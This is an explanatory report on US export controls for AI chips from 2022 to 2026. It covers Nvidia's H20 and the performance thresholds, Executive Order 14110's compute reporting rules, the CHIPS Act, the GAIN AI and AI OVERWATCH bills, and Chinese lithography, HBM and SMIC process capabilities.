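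BIS also began to require a licence for these chips anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. It wanted to stop Chinese firms from setting up server farms in third countries and training models there. BIS did not yet restrict remote access. A commenter had warned that Chinese users could rent computing power abroad, and BIS replied that it shared the concern and asked the public for ideas.

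BIS also continued to restrict specific companies by name. On the same day, it added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List. Contract manufacturers needed a licence to ship these companies the chips they had designed. BIS also published new warning signs to help the manufacturers recognise restricted designs submitted by customers.

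### Four Nvidia chips against the rule

The table applies both versions of the rule to Nvidia's specifications. For 8-bit numbers, Nvidia's H100 datasheet gives only the figure that is doubled by skipping zeros, 3,958 trillion operations a second, so the calculation uses half of it. This agrees with the specifications of the later H200, which has the same logic die. Lenovo Press lists both figures for that chip. The die areas are Nvidia's published figures, 826 mm² for the A100 and 814 mm² for the others. The H800 in the table is the plug-in card, and the other three are the modules Nvidia sells for large servers.

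| Chip | Speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Performance density | Link | Licence for China under the 2022 test? | Under the 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 1,513 at 8 bits | 12,104 | 14.9 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | No | No |

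The densities for the H100 and H20 match those in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). The A800 had the same TPP and density as the A100, so the revision covered it along with the H800.

### The H20

On 9 November 2023, about three weeks after BIS announced the new limits and before they took effect, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of three more chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. Patel, Nishball and Xie had assumed that BIS had closed every conceivable loophole. Mass production was supposed to begin within a month, but server makers had trouble with the H20, and Nvidia delayed that chip until early 2024.

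Nvidia designed the three chips closely around the published rule. Each falls just below a different threshold, according to the specifications in 3DTested's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed*. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, against a limit of 2,400. The L20, a smaller chip, has a density of 3.13, against a limit of 3.2. The L2, smaller still, has a higher density of 5.2, but its TPP is only 1,544, and the density limits start at a TPP of 1,600. All three chips were therefore exempt from both the licence requirement and the notification tier.

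Nvidia made the H20 from the H100's die, cutting its arithmetic speed by 85%. The rule did not limit memory, so Nvidia raised capacity from 80 to 96 gigabytes and bandwidth from 3.35 to 4.0 terabytes per second. The rule also no longer limited the speed of links between chips, so the H20 could have a 900 GB/s link, more than twice as fast as the A800's, as Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* notes. AMD followed with its own cut-down chip, the MI308, according to Tom's Hardware.

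Fast memory matters most when a model is writing an answer, because the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory to produce each token. A model with 70 billion parameters, all active and stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read that about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, so for a single user those are the most tokens per second each chip can write. Arithmetic speed hardly matters here, because the H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the parameters and only half a millisecond to do the arithmetic. On this calculation the H20 is 19% faster than the H100, close to the "over 20%" that Patel and his co-authors give for running language models.

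That advantage has limits. A busy service handles many users together, so one reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them, but the amount of arithmetic grows with the number of users. In this example, the H20's arithmetic takes as long as its memory reading at about 37 users, and the H100 is faster beyond about 44. The real crossover is higher because the chip must also read stored data on each user's conversation, which again favours fast memory. The H100 is also much faster at processing long prompts, because the chip handles all of a prompt's tokens together.

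Training, like reading a long prompt, processes thousands of tokens at a time, so the chip does a great deal of arithmetic each time it reads the parameters. The H100's peak arithmetic speed is 6.7 times the H20's. A 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP that needs about 29,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed would therefore need about 195,000 H20s at the same percentage. The H20 would probably get closer to its peak, because its memory and links are fast relative to its arithmetic, but even at 60% the developer would need 130,000 chips, plus the servers, cables and electricity to run them.

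BIS designed the rule to restrict this kind of training, and it did. The rule was less effective against reinforcement learning, which became a large part of training only later. Reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many answers, and the H20 is good at running models for that purpose.

### What designers can trade away

A performance limit is easy to check. The seller can check a chip against the limit using its datasheet, without finding out who really owns a company in Shenzhen or what it plans to do with its servers. A customs officer in any country can apply the same test. The limit also covers companies that nobody has heard of yet, which a list of restricted companies cannot do. These advantages are greatest for direct sales to China. A sale to Singapore or Dubai still depends on who the buyer is and where the chips go next.

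The main weakness of performance limits is that a designer can reduce whatever the rule measures and keep the rest. In 2022 Nvidia cut link speed, which mattered less than BIS had expected. BIS took a year to close the gap that had allowed the A800 and H800, and Nvidia had samples of their successors within weeks. In 2023 Nvidia had to cut arithmetic speed, which was a far bigger loss but mainly hurt training. BIS could have blocked the H20 with a limit on memory bandwidth, but did not require a license for it until April 2025.

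Adding more performance measures would leave fewer gaps but make the rule harder to follow. Commenters on the 2022 version complained that only a few specialists could understand it, and that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or refuse legitimate sales to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation. Extra measures can also cover products that nobody meant to restrict, which is why the 2023 revision needed an exemption for consumer chips.

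A limit on each chip also does not directly restrict how many chips a customer buys. The density measure helps by making it expensive to replace fast chips with a larger number of slow ones. Seven H20s have roughly the arithmetic speed of one H100, but they use seven full-size dies and more than eight times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A customer training models has to pay for all of that, but one running them may need no more H20s than H100s, so the limit barely restricted that kind of customer.

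Very small chips remain outside the rule. A chip one quarter the size of an A100 would score 1,248, below every threshold. Such chips are a poor way to build a large cluster, because the builder must package, connect and cool four times as many, and every extra connection adds delay and uses power. These drawbacks matter less when a model is small enough to run on one or two chips.

### A fixed limit against faster chips

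BIS set the limit at 4,800, just below the performance of a chip that was already two years old. The best chip available at the time performed at 3.3 times the limit. If Nvidia's best chips improve by about 62% a year, the pace that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, their performance relative to any fixed limit more than quadruples in three years.

The performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips has grown quickly. The H100 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. For chips released up to 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate a gap of 23.6 times. Based on the arithmetic, their uncontrolled chip appears to be the H20, which would give the best controlled chip a TPP of about 56,000. They add that recent policy changes could cut the gap to 3.54 times, so a gap this large lasts only as long as the government leaves the limit unchanged.

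The gap grows much more slowly for running models, because memory bandwidth grew only about 23% a year in the same data, or 1.9-fold over three years, compared with 4.3-fold for arithmetic speed. A chip like the H20 therefore stays useful for serving customers for years, even though it quickly falls behind for training.

This reasoning also assumes that Chinese buyers have no better chip available at home. BIS had told commenters that the controls, and its control-list entries in particular, were meant for "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make for itself. By November 2023 that was already less true of AI chips. Patel and his co-authors described a new Huawei processor, the Ascend 910B, which SMIC was making on a 7-nanometre process. They placed its performance between the A100's and the H100's, well above anything Nvidia could still sell in China without a licence. Several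 large Chinese cloud companies were buying it. A Chinese developer that could get enough 910Bs had little reason to want H20s for training, but the supply depended on how many 910Bs SMIC could make.

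## Why the October 2023 executive order called chip availability critical

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), a set of instructions to federal agencies about AI. Section 5.3(b) notes that AI runs on semiconductors and calls their availability "critical to AI competition". The clause is about competition between companies in the United States, not competition with China, although BIS had released its tighter export limits only 13 days earlier. It tells the Commerce Secretary how to carry out the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories and research, and does not restrict exports.

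### The four instructions

The clause told the Secretary to promote competition in four ways:

- give the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research body funded by the CHIPS Act, a flexible membership structure that would attract start-ups and small firms
- set up mentorship programmes to bring more people into the chip industry
- offer start-ups and small businesses more resources, such as money for equipment and facilities, research data, worker training, and design and manufacturing technology
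- consider competition when funding commercial research facilities, for example by giving small firms that develop AI chips access to some of the capacity

These instructions would help small chip designers, because test production is expensive and large factories have little reason to take small orders. None of them would supply chips to AI developers, who would benefit only indirectly. If more firms could design AI chips, Nvidia's customers would eventually have more suppliers to choose from.

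Other parts of the order show the domestic aim more clearly. Section 2(b) warns of dominant firms using semiconductors, computing power, cloud storage and data "to disadvantage competitors". Section 5.3(a) tells agencies to address "concentrated control of key inputs" and encourages the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, to consider using its powers. Section 5.2 comes closest to providing compute. It tells the National Science Foundation to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource within 90 days. The pilot gives researchers access to computers, data and models that agencies and companies contribute.

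### The shortage of 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, orders for Nvidia's H100 grew much faster than the company could fill them, and some buyers waited most of a year. TSMC could make enough logic dies, but its chairman, Mark Liu, said in September 2023 that it was short of CoWoS packaging, which joins the die to its memory. TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' demand, and Liu expected the shortage to last about 18 months. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was scarce too. In October, SK Hynix, the H100's main memory supplier, said it had already sold all the newest HBM it could make in 2024. Both companies had planned their capacity before ChatGPT, and new production lines take a long time to build.

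Nvidia therefore had to choose which customers to supply first. A cloud company's order for tens of thousands of chips, placed a year ahead, lets Nvidia book packaging and memory with much more confidence than a start-up's order for 500 chips for one project. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that Microsoft and Meta each bought about 150,000 H100s in 2023, enough for five simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP. It estimated that Google, Amazon and Oracle each bought about 50,000.

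Most smaller developers rented chips instead, often from Microsoft, Google or Amazon. All three were building their own AI models or investing heavily in companies that did, so a start-up could end up depending on a competitor for compute, which is the situation section 2(b) describes. Companies could also get chips without being large. CoreWeave, then a little-known cloud company in which Nvidia had invested, borrowed $2.3 billion in August 2023 with its Nvidia chips as collateral.

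The shortage also softened the effect of the export rule on Nvidia. The company told investors in October 2023 that it expected no meaningful near-term loss from the new limits because demand elsewhere was so strong. That demand later became the main argument for giving American customers priority.

### Reports on large models and clusters

The order also used compute to decide which AI projects the government should know about. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

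The order's first reporting requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. A company training or planning such a model had to describe the work and its security measures, say who held the trained model, and share the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The second requirement covered computing clusters in one data centre, connected by links of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. Owners had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

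About 100,000 H100s reach the cluster threshold if their speed is measured on 16-bit numbers. Half as many are enough if it is measured on 8-bit numbers, and the order did not specify which format to use. Running at 40% of its peak speed, a cluster right at the threshold would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the model threshold. A developer could also reach the model threshold by running 29,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed for 100 days, and would then have to report the model but not the cluster.

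The White House said in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun to require reports. In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent system, described in the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). Companies would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, and the link-speed threshold for reporting clusters would rise to 300 gigabits per second. Comments closed in October 2024, but BIS did not finish the rule before the administration changed. The rule-tracking website FR Tracker (2024) still listed it as a proposal in February 2026.

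President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* predicted that he would keep some of its aims, such as competing with China, but the reporting requirement lost its basis. The requirement had barely begun to matter, because the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3, came out in February 2025. The government may have heard about some large runs in advance, since companies had to report their plans as well as finished models. California used the same threshold of 10^26 operations to define the models covered by its 2025 law on frontier AI.

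### Identity checks on foreign cloud customers

A foreign developer that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them. Under the order, American cloud companies would therefore have to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department set its own definition, such a model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. The cloud companies would also have to make their foreign resellers verify each customer's identity, including name, address, source of payment and internet addresses.

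In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules on identity checks and on reports about AI training. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) notes that the identity checks originated in an order Trump signed on 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term. The proposed text, on Justia (2024), cites both presidents' orders. Revoking Biden's order therefore removed the basis for the reports on AI training but left Trump's instruction on identity checks in place. The department still had not finished the rule by March 2025, when AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as a proposal. BIS has since approached the problem through rules on chip sales. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the most recent, a November 2026 rule on third-party data centres abroad.

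The competition clause had mixed results. In August 2025 the Commerce Department took back control of $7.4 billion from Natcast, the non-profit that ran the National Semiconductor Technology Center, which was supposed to carry out the first of the four instructions. The research computing pilot survived, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a lasting version. Revoking the executive order did not affect the CHIPS Act's subsidies, because the act is a law.

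### What the CHIPS Act has paid for

The CHIPS Act set aside $39 billion to help companies build or expand chip factories in the United States. The US share of world chip manufacturing capacity had fallen from about 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), the Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion for 40 projects by the end of January 2025, plus $5.5 billion in loans. The department pays companies as they reach agreed milestones. Another 12 companies had preliminary agreements, but public records showed no final awards for them by June 2026.

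About 59% of the award money ($18 billion) went to projects for the most advanced logic chips, and about 20% ($6 billion) went to advanced memory. This split suits the act's broad aim of bringing chipmaking back to the United States, but it is a poor match for the shortages that have held back AI, first in packaging and, since 2025, in memory.

The factories are also opening slowly. TSMC delayed mass production at its first plant in Phoenix, Arizona, from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers to install the equipment. That plant produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, but TSMC still had to package Blackwell chips in Taiwan. Micron, the only American maker of HBM, has postponed opening its first New York factory from 2028 to late 2030. The last of the 40 projects is not due until 2033.

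Trump told Congress in March 2025 to "get rid of" the CHIPS Act, and argued that tariffs would do more to make companies build in the United States. Congress instead raised the act's tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%. The administration kept the subsidies but pressed for better terms. TSMC and Micron increased their planned investments, and the government converted $8.9 billion of support for Intel into a 9.9% stake in the company. Under that deal, Intel no longer has to meet the construction milestones in its original contract. The act's funding for factories ended with the 2026 fiscal year, and the tax credit applies only to projects that start construction before 31 December 2026.

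American AI developers have far more compute than in 2023, but most of it came from chips that private companies ordered from factories in Asia. The largest buyers have kept their advantage, and smaller developers still usually rent compute from much larger companies.

### The GAIN AI Act

In September 2025 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed a more direct way to increase supply at home. Their Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would have made chip companies offer their products to American buyers before selling to China. According to the text in the Congressional Record (2025), Americans were waiting "many months, if not longer" for the latest chips while production for countries under a US arms embargo took up capacity.

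Suppose Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 H20s to a Chinese company. It would first have to publish the price and quantity and give American buyers at least 15 business days to request some or all of the chips on the same terms. Any American who asked would come before the Chinese customer. Nvidia would then have to certify three more things when it applied for an export licence:

- it had no backlog of American orders for that chip or a comparable one
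- it could not foresee the sale causing a backlog or reducing production capacity for American customers
- it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones

BIS would have to refuse any application without this certification. The requirement to have no backlog is stricter than the 15-day offer. Few American companies would want an H20 when they could legally buy something much faster, so Nvidia might complete the offer without any of them buying the chips. But if customers were still waiting for H200s, and BIS considered the two chips comparable, Nvidia could not sign the certification, so the bill could effectively ban these exports during a general shortage.

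The bill would also have closed the gap in the 2023 rule that let Nvidia sell the H20 without a licence. The bill covered any chip with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, and the H20's bandwidth is well above that.

Supporters based their argument on the shortage. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that every advanced chip sold abroad was one that Americans could not use, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world. Carson's claim is strongest when the exported chip and the one Americans want need the same scarce part. An H20 carries more high-bandwidth memory than an H100, so during a memory shortage it may use more of the scarce part than a better chip would. The claim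 is weaker if the H20 uses an older type of memory whose production line cannot quickly switch to the newer one. Sales to China also fund expansion, but that helps little while suppliers already have more orders than they can fill.

Critics worried about the GAIN AI Act's effect on American chip companies. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that buyers have less reason to negotiate if they know someone else can take over the deal at the last minute, and predicted that the public notices would lower the value of American chips worldwide. It also found the wording vague enough for officials to make arbitrary decisions. The damage would depend partly on which countries the bill covered. It applied to countries under an arms embargo and to any country that US intelligence judged to be hosting, or planning to host, a military or intelligence facility belonging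 to one of them. Djibouti, where China has a naval base, would presumably qualify.

CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill would restrict older chips that pose no threat to national security. That is a good argument against an ordinary export control, but this bill is about supply at home, and a harmless chip can still use up scarce memory. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, urged Republican senators to drop the bill. According to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the administration thought it would hinder sales of American chips around the world and conflict with recent deals on sales to China.

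The GAIN AI Act offered less to small companies than its sponsors suggested. Several small buyers could combine their requests, but a large cloud company such as Microsoft, which supported the bill, could also request the whole shipment. The act gave all American buyers priority over Chinese ones but left them to compete with each other, whereas Executive Order 14110 had tried to protect small firms from larger American rivals.

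### From GAIN to AI OVERWATCH

The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill, by 77 votes to 20 (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). The House version had no such provision, and negotiators left it out of the final law after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, according to Lawfare, a site on national security law.

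Part of the idea survived in BIS's January 2026 rule, which opened a route for H200 sales to China. One of its conditions was that exports must not reduce US supply. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) says the rule adopted GAIN's core principles.

In April 2026, Banks and Warren introduced a successor, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which drops the right of first refusal and moves the burden from the seller to the government. At least 30 days before approving a sale of advanced chips to China, BIS would have to certify to Congress that the sale would not harm the supply of such chips, or of their main components (HBM is the bill's example), to Americans. BIS would find that hard to certify while memory limits how many AI chips anyone can make.

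The bill has come much closer to becoming law than GAIN did. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it to the new defence bill, giving the last approval needed from lawmakers to do so. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. According to a Bloomberg report relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), the House's bill now includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, and Congress is on track to pass the new controls within days.

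## Chip-making machines and memory, 2019–2026

Limits on what Nvidia can sell to China would matter little if China could make equally good chips in large numbers. The United States and its allies have therefore also restricted China's access to chip-making machines, the engineers who keep them running, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The oldest of these restrictions still in force covers the most advanced lithography machines.

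### What DUV and EUV machines can print

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, the mask, and projects a reduced image onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the image can be:

smallest feature ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the machine can focus. The factor k depends on the mask, the coating and the lighting. It cannot fall below 0.25 for dense lines in a single exposure, and good factories get it down to about 0.28.

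The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. At a k of 0.28, their limit is about 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 40 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Glass absorbs this light, so they use mirrors instead of lenses, with an aperture of 0.33. At a k of 0.3, their limit is about 12 nm.

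Each line needs a gap beside it, so 40 nm lines repeat every 80 nm, a distance engineers call the pitch. A "7 nm" chip needs wires at a pitch of about 40 nm; despite the name, no wire is 7 nm wide. Unlike DUV, EUV can print such wires in one exposure.

Factories using DUV machines make finer patterns in stages. They print lines 80 nm apart, coat them with a thin film, and etch the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. They then remove the original lines, leaving two thin walls for each, so the pattern repeats every 40 nm. Repeating the process gives four walls per original line. The walls are always long and parallel, so the factory has to expose the wafer again, through other masks, to cut them into separate wires.

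The extra rounds take time. If a layer needs three exposures instead of one, a lithography machine can finish that layer on only a third as many wafers, and the factory needs more machines for coating, etching and inspection. Yield, the share of chips that work, also falls, because each exposure must line up with the last to within a few nanometres. If 30 extra steps each ruined 1% of the chips, the factory would lose 26% of its output.

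Large chips suffer most, because one defect can ruin the whole die. A common approximation is:

yield ≈ e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area)

A factory that makes good phone chips may still struggle to make AI chips, because larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 76% of the 140 mm² dies for Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip would work. Only 26% would work for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's 2025 AI chip, which has two logic dies of 665 mm² each. Huawei shrank the dies in its 2026 AI chip to about 400 mm², which would raise the share that work, or yield, to 45% on the same assumption. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason for the change.

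### From the EUV licence to the allied rules of 2023

A Chinese customer ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018. After US officials lobbied against the sale, the Dutch government let the export licence lapse in 2019 and never renewed it. ASML could still sell China any of its DUV machines.

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of American equipment to Chinese factories making advanced chips. The rules covered logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or smaller, DRAM (ordinary working memory) at 18 nm or smaller, and flash memory with 128 layers or more. They also required "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, to get a licence before helping such factories develop or make chips, even if the factory used no American machines. American toolmakers pulled staff out of Chinese plants within days, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

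The rule put American companies at a disadvantage because the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could keep selling to the same factories, as long as they sent no American staff. The US government spent the following months negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's newer immersion DUV machines that September.

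The Dutch rule left out two older immersion models that can also make 7 nm-class chips with enough repeated patterning. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over shipments of those machines to advanced Chinese factories, and a year later the Dutch government took over the licensing. Chinese companies bought heavily while they could, and China's share of ASML's revenue rose from about 14% in 2022 to about 36% in 2024.

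### The Mate 60

In late August 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone. SMIC made the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000S, on a 7 nm-class process named N+2. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that N+2 is said to be a close copy of TSMC's N7.

The phone was weaker evidence that the controls had failed than many people in Washington believed. TSMC had made its own first 7 nm chips without EUV, so withholding EUV was not certain to stop SMIC from doing the same. According to Ahmad and Wagner (2026), *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, SMIC had also been shipping an earlier 7 nm process since 2022. It already owned the machines, and the October 2022 rule could slow further purchases but could not take those machines back.

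The phone did show that SMIC could use the process for a mass-market product. Raimondo said a few weeks later that the government had no evidence SMIC could make such chips "at scale". Huawei released two more phone chips made on N+2 over the next two years.

### The December 2024 rule

On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its largest package of controls on chip manufacturing since 2022. The main document, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), explains that China had responded to earlier controls by funding its own toolmakers and building alternative factories. In response, BIS restricted more types of equipment and added about 140 companies to the Entity List, including several of those toolmakers.

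BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to machines that foreign companies make abroad. A machine could fall under the rule merely because it contained a chip made with US technology, as almost every modern machine does. But BIS exempted equipment from Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries, which it expected to apply their own controls. Companies in Japan and the Netherlands, the two most important foreign suppliers, therefore remained subject mainly to their own governments' rules.

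The package restricted HBM for the first time. BIS set the limit at 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of the memory stack. A stack of HBM2E, which dates from 2020, delivers about 460 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 mm², about twice the limit. In practice the rule covered every kind of HBM then in production, including Samsung's and SK Hynix's. It did not cover HBM already inside a finished processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20.

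Suppliers did not have to comply with the HBM limits until 31 December, and reports of a coming rule had circulated since the summer, so Chinese companies had time to stockpile more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million of Huawei's AI chips by Epoch AI's estimate. The stockpile kept Huawei's production going through 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

### TSMC's dies in Huawei's AI chips

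In October 2024, a processor die made by TSMC was found in a Huawei AI chip. Press reports identified TSMC's customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. The think tank CSIS later reported an estimate that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million TSMC-made dies this way. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so that would be enough for about a million chips.

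A later teardown of the 910C found HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix as well as logic dies from TSMC, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's best AI chip of 2025 relied on foreign factories for the two parts that are hardest to make, so the chip's production that year is a poor guide to what China can make alone.

BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule. A factory that makes an advanced logic chip, broadly one at 16 nm or below, must now presume that it is a restricted data-centre chip. The factory no longer has to know or suspect that the customer is lying before it needs a licence. It can set the presumption aside in three ways:

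- the designer is a company that BIS has approved or that meets its conditions for authorisation
- the factory packages the chip itself, outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors
- an approved packaging company confirms the transistor count

The transistor limit separates phone chips from AI chips fairly well. A 140 mm² phone die at 7 nm-class density has at most about 16 billion transistors. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, has 54 billion on 826 mm², and at that density one of Huawei's 665 mm² dies would have about 44 billion. A factory or packager can check an approximate count against the design and the finished die much more easily than it can find out who really placed the order. The rule is weaker against a designer who splits a large processor into several small dies and has another company join them, which is why BIS included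 packaging companies in the rule.

In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways factories and packagers can overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The options now depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered.

### SMIC's newest process

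Huawei's Kirin 9030, from late 2025, is the first chip known to be made on N+3, SMIC's third 7 nm-class process. Ahmad and Wagner cut one open and compared it with a chip made on TSMC's N6, a process for which TSMC could use EUV.

| Measurement | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch of the lowest wiring layer | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Pitch of the next wiring layer | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| Distance between transistor gates | 57 nm | 57 nm |
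| Transistors per mm² | 113 million | 108 million |

SMIC slightly beat N6 on density but needed more patterning to do it. The 32.5 nm layer is too fine for one round of pattern doubling, so SMIC had to double twice, while N6 needed only double patterning. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reports that N+3 is still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes, which date from 2020. A TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expects "significant yield challenges" from the tight wiring. SMIC does not publish its yields, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its capacity goes to defective chips.

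Huawei's phone chip performs about as well as the chips in leading Android phones from three years earlier. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's core design, but much of it is due to the newer factories Apple can use. Power matters even more in a data centre, where electricity and cooling limit how many chips an operator can run.

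Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could reach about 138 million transistors per mm² on its next process, N+4, roughly equal to TSMC's first 5 nm process. N+4 would need double doubling on at least one more wiring layer, and each further step would cost more and leave less room for error. TSMC is also advancing, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's until at least 2030.

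Huawei hopes to get round the problem by stacking logic layers, a method it calls LogicFolding. Its roadmap shows 295 million transistors per mm² in 2031, counting every layer in the stack. Counted the same way, an AMD chip due in 2026 would have 460 million per mm². Huawei's first AI chip with stacked logic is due in 2030.

Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 manufacturing processes to another chipmaker, Hua Hong. A restriction that names SMIC is less effective once other companies can use the same processes.

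### China's EUV prototype and its memory makers

EUV would remove most of these difficulties. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. It could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government was targeting 2028 for working chips, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese machines to be ready for production until after 2030. ASML took nearly two decades to go from its first prototypes to commercial production, even with help from German and American suppliers. China would have to replace the mirrors and light sources those suppliers provided.

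Memory is the tighter limit for now. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is only beginning to make HBM in volume, and Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best. Epoch AI cites estimates that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Even so, it calculates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and 11 times as much in 2028.

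Logic dies are a smaller problem than HBM, as a rough calculation shows. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 mm². At a yield of 45%, about 64 would work, enough for 32 two-die AI chips. A million chips a year would then take only about 2,600 wafers a month. Even at far lower yields, SMIC could make more logic dies than Huawei has HBM for. Huawei has already designed one version of its 2026 chip to use slower, ordinary memory. That version has 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, compared with 4 terabytes per second for the HBM version.

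BIS did not put CXMT on the Entity List in December 2024, although HBM was a main subject of that month's controls. CXMT could therefore still buy equipment that BIS had not restricted for China as a whole. The estimates above depend on CXMT getting enough machines and learning to stack memory reliably, and either could take longer than planned.

### Servicing and spare parts

The chip-making machines already in China need constant maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff at customers' factories to calibrate equipment and replace worn parts. American companies may not do this work at advanced Chinese factories, but Dutch and Japanese companies still may, even on machines they can no longer sell there. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which argues for tighter rules, counts hundreds of Dutch immersion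 DUV machines in China.

Some experts believe these machines would stop working within a year without their makers' help. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because most of the engineers who provide that help are Chinese and live in China. If ASML and Tokyo Electron left, Chinese chipmakers could hire those engineers, probably at higher pay.

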